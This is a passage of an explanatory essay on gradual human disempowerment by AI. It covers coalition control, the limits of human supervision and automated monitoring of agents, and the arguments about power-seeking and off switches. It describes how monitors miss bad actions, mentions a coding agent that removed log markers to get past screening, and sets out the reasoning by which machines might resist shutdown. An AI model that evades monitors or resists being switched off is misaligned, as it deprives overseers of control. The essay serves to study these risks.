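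Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. In an invented example, a committee of five decides by majority, so it has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If an AI system replaces one member, only four of the ten groups consist entirely of people. After a second replacement there is one such group, and after a third there are none, and the three AI systems can decide everything by themselves. The first replacement removes six all-human groups, more than either of the later ones, although it would probably worry people least.

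People can lose the power to decide even if they keep all their seats. Suppose the five members all stay and four AI systems join them. A majority now needs five votes, and of the 126 possible groups of five, only one is entirely human. If a fifth AI system joins, a majority needs six votes, so the people can no longer decide anything on their own, even if they all agree. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, and they call the simpler case, in which fewer people take part in decisions, human disenfranchisement.

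Their third mechanism, agenda control, leaves the membership alone. An AI system that never votes can still shape the result by choosing what people vote on. Suppose three councillors have money for a hospital, a school or a road, and each has a different order of preference:

- Anna prefers the hospital, then the school, then the road.
- Ben prefers the school, then the road, then the hospital.
- Carla prefers the road, then the hospital, then the school.

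Suppose three councillors are choosing between a hospital, a school and a road by voting on two options at a time. Two of them prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the hospital. If the software that prepares their meetings puts the school against the road first, the school wins that vote and then loses to the hospital. If it starts with the hospital against the school, the road wins overall. If it starts with the road against the hospital, the school wins overall. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner, even though all three councillors vote freely. Software that leaves out an option has even more power, because nobody may know that the option existed.

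In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. No group can decide anything without all of that coalition's members, so everyone outside it has become irrelevant. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also fits this definition, because its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. The number of minimal coalitions therefore means little unless one also knows who is in them.

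In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons for thinking that the end state would be irreversible, which the mathematics does not show by itself. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from every institution that relied on it would be slow and expensive. These predictions are plausible, and an organisation could guard against the loss of skills by having some staff keep practising the work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking regularly whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. They also suggest that governments consider a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide military matters and run critical infrastructure.

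Boudreaux would track how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system handles. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to measure these when a new model comes out. The method suits a board, a council or a court, where someone can list the members. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the economy and culture as much as about the state, and there it is much harder to say which coalition decides the price of bread or what people find funny.

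### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case against expecting AI to escape human direction. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform society over decades. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restates the argument and answers some of its critics.

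They start from the long chain of events between a new ability and its effect on society. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides on the essay use programming as an example. A language model is the method, a code editor built on it is the product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are its early adopters. Each stage can move only so fast, and adaptation may be the hardest because many people must change their rules together. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious.

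Benefits and harms come from use, so the long chain of steps leading to use gives people many chances to intervene. A regulator can require tests before a hospital uses a diagnostic system, an insurer can refuse to cover it, and doctors can ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A more capable diagnostic system, for example, would still need a licence.

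Their argument about safety does not depend on their argument about slow adoption. They think people can control AI systems without first making sure that the systems have the right goals, and that such control does not seem particularly hard or require scientific breakthroughs. Their methods include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that halt a system when its behaviour goes outside set limits. They also recommend giving each system only the access it needs for its task, and proving mathematically that critical software does what it should.

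Much of this counts against a sudden takeover, but less against a gradual loss of influence. People hand work over at the same points where they can intervene. A bank that tests a lending system for three years before adopting it has used its leverage well, but the system still ends up making the loans. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice a problem, but it does not show that they will stop handing work over at any particular point.

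*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes a related objection. On its reading, Narayanan expects AI to eventually make most of the decisions that someone like Apple's Tim Cook makes now. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needed brains, and the post asks what they would move to when machines replace brains as well. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not show that the essay is wrong.

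Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI proved better than professional canvassers at raising money for charity, it would be less safe to assume that people will keep their advantage over AI in public debate, on which their other means of control depend. This would not refute the prediction, however, because giving to charity is not necessarily against the donor's interests.

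According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, the essay implies that new laws against catastrophic AI would be premature because nobody yet knows what they should target. Waiting is sensible if people can still act once they know more. Kulveit and colleagues' main worry is that people may have lost the means to act by then.

### The case that people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises another objection to the gradual scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition, which he finds implausible. Their feedback loops all make things worse, and they leave out negative feedback, in which a growing problem provokes a reaction that slows it down.

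People react to what they believe about a technology as much as to what it does. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for redundancies may organise against it whether or not AI caused the job losses. Jedlička expects a conflict between people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, who would defend it, and people who had lost work or independence to it.

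Jedlička sees past protests by workers over new technology as early signs of larger ones, especially because many of the workers now affected are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. He also cites the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, which was partly to get rules on the use of AI.

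He also expects countries to differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI directly. A single decision can redirect a whole industry, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by fixing a standard gauge in 1846. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", in Kulveit and colleagues' phrase. He expects a split even within families, with some people growing attached to AI companions and others resenting machines that tell them what to do.

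Jedlička proposes separating two events that writers usually treat as one. The technological singularity is the supposed moment when AI becomes capable of transforming everything. The social singularity, his term, is a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect that moment. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one, so a warning that enough people believe may turn out false because they acted on it.

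This is a useful correction, but part of it does not refute the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe what would happen if current trends and incentives continued, and Jedlička acknowledges that they discuss what governments could do about it. If people revolted and regained control, the warning would have been useful rather than mistaken.

Resistance had mixed results in his examples. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the power looms stayed. The Swing rioters may have done better, because the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale afterwards. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios could not make new films and series without them. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers, and people would lose this kind of influence in the gradual scenario.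 Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that strikes and civil disobedience might not work against a ruler who could replace people with AI workers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

So resistance is most likely to succeed early, while machines still depend on many people, but that is also when the losses are smallest and the fewest people feel them. Jedlička concedes that a suppressed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest, and that people could lose control permanently even if they lived peacefully alongside AI. His paper shows that the path would probably be rougher than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but it gives less reason to expect a different outcome.

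### What adoption and employment figures can show

Surveys give some idea of how much companies have handed over to AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the consultancy McKinsey asks companies what they gain from it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents said AI had at least some effect on their company's operating profit.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a result like this, since they think organisations take years to adapt to a new technology. But profit is a poor measure of influence, because a bank can hand its lending decisions to software without making more profit. A count of firms can also be misleading, because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with millions of customers. Influence could move to machines in a few hundred large organisations while the national average hardly changed.

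Employment figures suggest that AI is affecting young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a paper by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found a relative decline of 13% in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in those jobs held steady or grew, so they still had the bargaining power that comes from being needed. But today's junior staff would normally be in charge in twenty years, and most of them learn judgement by doing routine work. If firms stop hiring beginners, they may later have nobody able to take decisions back from a machine, which is one of Boudreaux's reasons for expecting the loss of influence to be irreversible.

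Large changes could still follow a period of stable employment. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which firms choose how to combine people with AI. Under some conditions, firms gradually reduce the share of people. Under others, firms staffed by people survive until production by AI becomes cheaper, and then the whole industry switches. Unemployment could therefore rise slowly and then jump, with the change becoming more abrupt as AI systems get better at coordinating their work. The model uses illustrative numbers and does not predict whether or when such a jump will happen.

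Job figures also don't show when people lose influence but keep their jobs. A loan officer who used to judge applications and now approves whatever the software recommends is still counted as a loan officer, on the same salary. To see the difference, someone would have to check the bank's records for how often she rejects the software's recommendations.

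## Why human supervision weakens as machines become faster and more numerous

A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends is supervising it only on paper. To actually supervise it, she would have to notice a doubtful recommendation, understand what is wrong with it, decide what to do, and intervene before the bank pays out. She would then have to see whether her intervention worked, which makes these steps a loop. Chin and colleagues list ways such loops fail. Information may come late or in too little detail, the person deciding may freeze or stick to a rule that no longer fits, and the intervention may come at the wrong moment.

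All four steps have to succeed, so small weaknesses add up. A supervisor who manages each step nine times out of ten completes all four only about two times out of three. The steps also have to be finished before the damage is done. A driver may need a second and a half to see an obstacle and start braking. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car covers 45 metres in that time, so even good brakes would not stop it from hitting an obstacle 40 metres away.

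### Machines that act before people can judge them

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) also uses the example of a car that hits a wall before its driver can react. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was answering people who dismissed Butler's prediction because they thought a machine could produce only what people had put into it. His counterexample was a draughts program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

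Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does. But they may understand it only long after the machine has finished, when their criticism is too late to prevent anything.

Wiener also saw that being able to stop a machine is not enough. People with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand because they don't feel their body's position. Someone who can switch a machine off but doesn't know what it is doing has a similar problem. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. Bottle-making is not especially fast, so the danger depends on how quickly the machine acts compared with how quickly its owner finds out.

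Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Supervision then has to happen before the machine starts. This advice is hard to apply to today's AI models because nobody writes the rules they end up following.

### The flash crash of 2010

Share trading had become too fast for human supervision by 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of leading American shares suddenly fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

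Regulators traced the fall to a program that was selling E-Minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, for a single investment firm. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed these sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves because too few other buyers were left.

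At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but could not complete trades (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). Selling pressure eased and prices steadied. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The recovery began as soon as the pause ended, though nobody can know what prices would have done without it.

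People had written the rule for the pause in advance, and stopping a market for five seconds does little harm, but those conditions do not hold everywhere. The pause covered only one market, and a second crisis was just starting in individual shares, some of which sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, a remedy that works only where people can undo what the machines have done. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

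Armed forces face the same shortage of time when missiles approach a ship. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise that judgement beforehand by choosing where and for how long a weapon operates. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop the attack or request operator input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Countries have discussed international rules at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding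 treaty.

### What automation does to its supervisors

Even when people have enough time, they may not be able to use it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which people were supposed to take over when the automatic controls failed. She pointed out that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the jobs that nobody knew how to automate, including handling emergencies.

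Operators who have spent months only watching lose their fine sense of timing. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong when a person has to take over, so the job then demands more skill than normal.

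Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control.

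Bainbridge's most serious point is that if a company uses a computer because the computer makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to tell which of those decisions to reject. She called judging them an impossible task.

Skills may fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

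Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either on the real process or in a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. An organisation that automated to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for that training.

### Experiments on people who check machines

Psychologists call it "automation complacency" when people don't check a machine carefully enough because it usually works. In a classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation. A program watched the engine gauges for faults, and the volunteers had to catch any that it missed. They caught about a third of those faults when the program's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a further experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught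 nearly all the faults the program missed. People with several jobs neglect the one that a machine seems to be doing well, so complacency isn't simply laziness.

Experienced supervisors catch more of a machine's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) to rate, along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

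Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations available. They could ignore the advice and knew that such systems make mistakes. Doctors who saw only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning. Those who saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

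Wrong advice was common in both medical experiments. A system in real use may be wrong only once in a thousand cases, which gives the people checking it much less reason to stay alert, so they would probably do worse than the people in the experiments. Checking everything thoroughly can also hurt performance. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

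### More situations than responses

Even alert and skilled supervisors can keep a result steady only if their responses are at least as varied as the disturbances they face, a principle known as Ashby's law of requisite variety.

Suppose a machine can go wrong in 12 ways, its supervisor has three remedies, and no remedy leads to the same result for two different faults. Each remedy can then produce the desired result for at most one fault, so the supervisor can fix no more than three of the 12 and would need 12 remedies to fix them all. Better judgement about when to use her three remedies would not let her fix the other nine faults.

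An off switch gets around this limit because it stops the machine whatever the fault. Bainbridge therefore recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and neither could a hospital or a power grid that had come to depend on AI. So the more people rely on a machine, the less they can use its off switch.

Chin and colleagues note that supervisors can also lack time or reach, and that many small disturbances at once can overwhelm a system that could handle each one alone.

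### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of who checks what. A developer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before the company merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number submitted per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. The paper also compares each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that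 of colleagues in the same months, and its main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times the earlier level.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

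The absolute numbers changed even more. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

Two common measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted, or undid, earlier changes fell slightly. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because less careful reviewers approve bad code along with good. The revert rate is better evidence, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if much more faulty code had got through. Quality therefore does not seem to have dropped suddenly. But developers revert only the faults they notice, so the rate does not capture undiscovered security holes, or code that works but that nobody at the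 company understands well enough to repair.

The cause seems to have been the volume of pull requests more than blind trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer from the first review to merging. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

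Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%, though only to 40% in projects that were active throughout.

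*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests (proposed code changes) made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from outsiders got through with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas outsiders faced more scrutiny when people worked without AI. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those written by people, although all five agents' work merged faster on average.

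### Thirty thousand agents

Human review becomes harder still when agents work in large numbers. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Suppose each agent takes two actions an hour that are important enough to check, and one person can check 30 an hour. Checking all 60,000 actions each hour would then require 2,000 people. Agents can work day and night, so the company would need 8,400 reviewers to keep 2,000 on duty at all times if each worked 40 hours a week.

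If only 100 reviewers are on duty, they read 3,000 actions an hour, or 5% of the total. If they recognise 80% of the bad actions they read, they catch 4% of all bad actions. When the number of agents doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they catch 2%.

Catching 4% of bad actions can be enough if the same fault recurs. After 50 bad actions, the chance that the reviewers have caught at least one is about 87%, because 0.96 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.13. They can then look for the cause and correct it in every agent. Auditors rely on the same principle when they check a sample of a company's invoices. But a single action that does irreversible harm has a 96% chance of getting past the reviewers.

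The assumption that reviewers recognise 80% is also generous. If one action in 10,000 is bad, the agents take six bad actions an hour, and the reviewers together see an average of 0.3 an hour. Each reviewer would see one about every 333 hours, or eight working weeks, and Bainbridge said people cannot do this kind of watching.

### Letting machines do the screening

Software can read everything and pass only what looks suspicious to human reviewers. Suppose a screening program flags 90% of the bad actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Each hour it flags about five of the six bad actions and 600 harmless ones. Twenty people can read all the flagged actions, and if they still recognise 80% of the bad ones they see, they catch 72% of all the bad actions, far more than 100 reviewers would catch without the program.

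Anthropic already uses software to supervise its AI agents. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks each of the agents' actions before it is carried out, usually within seconds. In the company's analysis of more than a billion agent decisions from August, the monitor had blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. A person sees about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, and only software reviews the rest.

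People then have to trust the software, and these figures give them little basis for doing so. A monitor may block very little because the agents behave well or because it misses most of what they do wrong, and reviewers might not notice the difference. If the screening program in the example flagged only 45% of bad actions instead of 90%, the reviewers would catch 36% of the total instead of 72%, but they would still get about 600 flags an hour, almost all of them false alarms.

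A company can test its screening program by feeding it examples of bad actions and counting how many it flags. The test covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge made the same objection to training operators in simulators, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

A second screening program may help. If each program misses 10% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If both come from the same model, they may miss mostly the same actions, and together still miss close to 10%. The miss rate could also rise if agents learn to pass the screening without behaving any better, as the coding agent that removed the log markers did.

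## The argument that capable machines would seek control

According to a well-known argument in AI research, almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to avoid screening, even if nobody built it to seek power. An agent that gets past a screening program by accident may well be caught next time, but one with a reason to avoid screening is harder to catch because it will use whatever gaps it finds.

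In this argument, a machine has a goal if it chooses actions by how much they contribute to some result, whether or not it feels or wishes anything. A chess program, for example, chooses moves that make winning more likely.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It runs roughly as follows:

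1. Intelligence does not determine goals, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. For most final goals, a machine is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps its goal, becomes more capable and gains resources.
3. A capable machine does what makes success more likely.
4. Capable machines with very different goals will therefore tend to protect themselves and gather resources.
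5. People can switch machines off, change their goals and use up the same resources, so these machines would have reason to take control away from people.

Researchers call the fourth step instrumental convergence, because machines with different goals would converge on the same means, or instruments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the case for self-preservation by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats Bostrom's example of a machine that only calculates digits of π. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anyone who might stop it.

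In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares our position to the gorilla's. Gorillas and humans descend from the same apes, but humans became more intelligent, and whether gorillas survive now depends on what people decide to do with their forests. People harmed gorillas mostly by clearing land for other purposes, with no wish to rule them. Russell asks whether humans could stay in charge of their own future alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. The comparison leaves out some of our advantages, since gorillas did not design humans, could not test them and had no off switch.

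### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated part of the argument mathematically. They describe a machine's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward. The researchers ask which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards.

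Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each outcome's value is an independent random draw from the same distribution, all four are equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on led to 999 outcomes, it would be best 999 times in 1,000.

The theorem does not require the values to be random. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any given rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

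In this argument, the power of a state is how well the machine could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. If each reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a free choice of three lasting outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Power in this sense means having options, and a machine can have it without any control over people.

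One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player from the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most rewards, including many unrelated to the game's own score.

The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, that the machine can observe everything relevant and that it always acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the machine maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are seldom like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and covers any way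 of deciding that depends on the expected value of outcomes.

A more serious problem is that the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers try to choose good ones. Suppose again that the four values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that training adds 0.5 to the value of shutting down when told to. Staying on is then best only about 27% of the time. If training adds 1, staying on is never better, however many outcomes it leads to.

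A trained model also might not pursue its reward at all, since it can score well in training and still have a different goal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore predicts only that, insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting outcomes this way. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is usually best. Similarly, if the small example had five versions of "off" that differed only in the colour of a light, each with its own random value, staying on would be best only three times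 in eight. Either developers could remove the danger by adding pointless states, or a sensible machine would treat all these states as one, in which case we can learn little from the number of outcomes about what it would do.

Thorstad is right that the exact fractions depend on how one divides the world into outcomes. But a machine that stays on can usually bring about results that differ in more than the colour of a light, so the general point about options still holds. The theorem does not show that machines would take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal machines would gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why this would happen.

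### Whether a useful thing is worth pursuing

Something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve itself or hoard resources first, since this would delay the milk.

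Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent machine could have any desires, and asks what it would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible ones. In a single decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Staying on was better three times in four in the earlier example because the machine could choose again afterwards. If chance picked one of the three outcomes instead, staying on would be better only half the time, provided the values are spread evenly around their average.

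He does find that a machine with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. In many decisions it is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, and to choose actions that may give it more choices later. But he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology.

A machine that tends towards options with more choices may still risk its own destruction, as a game of Russian roulette shows. Suppose a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that destroys it one time in six. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with playing and only one begins with the safe option, so a machine with randomly chosen desires will usually prefer to play. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer a machine fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

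One outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent machine.

Gallow's argument is a good reply to the claim that rationality alone leads to catastrophe. It applies less well to the systems that companies build, because their goals are not chosen at random. Developers train agents on difficult tasks for which money, computing power and access to other systems are useful, and this makes goals that call for such resources more likely than Gallow assumes.

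The tendency to keep one's desires comes closest to Bostrom's list, but even that is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality requires a machine to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Once the machine has dropped a goal, it is not irrational for failing to pursue it. A critic quoted on LessWrong, an online forum, replied that developers will probably build AI systems that care about keeping their preferences, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not.

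Thorstad adds that disaster requires machines to seek so much power that people permanently lose control, so showing that they would seek some power is not enough. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they value the welfare of people elsewhere at least somewhat.

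### When a machine would let people switch it off

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examined when a machine would let people switch it off.

The game has a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know for certain whether the action is good for her.

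Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she knows whether the action is good, she allows it if it is and switches the robot off if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

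The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, and it can become a loss if the person makes mistakes. In the last column of this table, the person wrongly allows or stops the action 15% of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting for a person who errs 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |
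| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.4 |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait for the person only if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting at once. A robot that is 90% sure would be wrong 10% of the time, so it should bypass a person who errs 15% of the time. A robot that was completely certain would gain nothing by waiting, even for a person who never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot unsure whether its action is good always gains by deferring to a fully rational person. They also accept that robots should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot may wrongly treat an adult the same way. It might be overconfident, and experiments suggest that people who check machines often make mistakes.

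Developers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a very unsure robot does little useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. In the game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. If it had other ways to learn, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

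Most importantly, the robot's goal in the game is to do what is good for the person. If it instead got 10 for acting whether or not that helped her, waiting would reduce its average to 6, because she would stop it 40% of the time. The game therefore shows that the right goal would remove the reason to resist being switched off, but it doesn't show how to give a trained model that goal.

### Whether machines without instincts would seek anything

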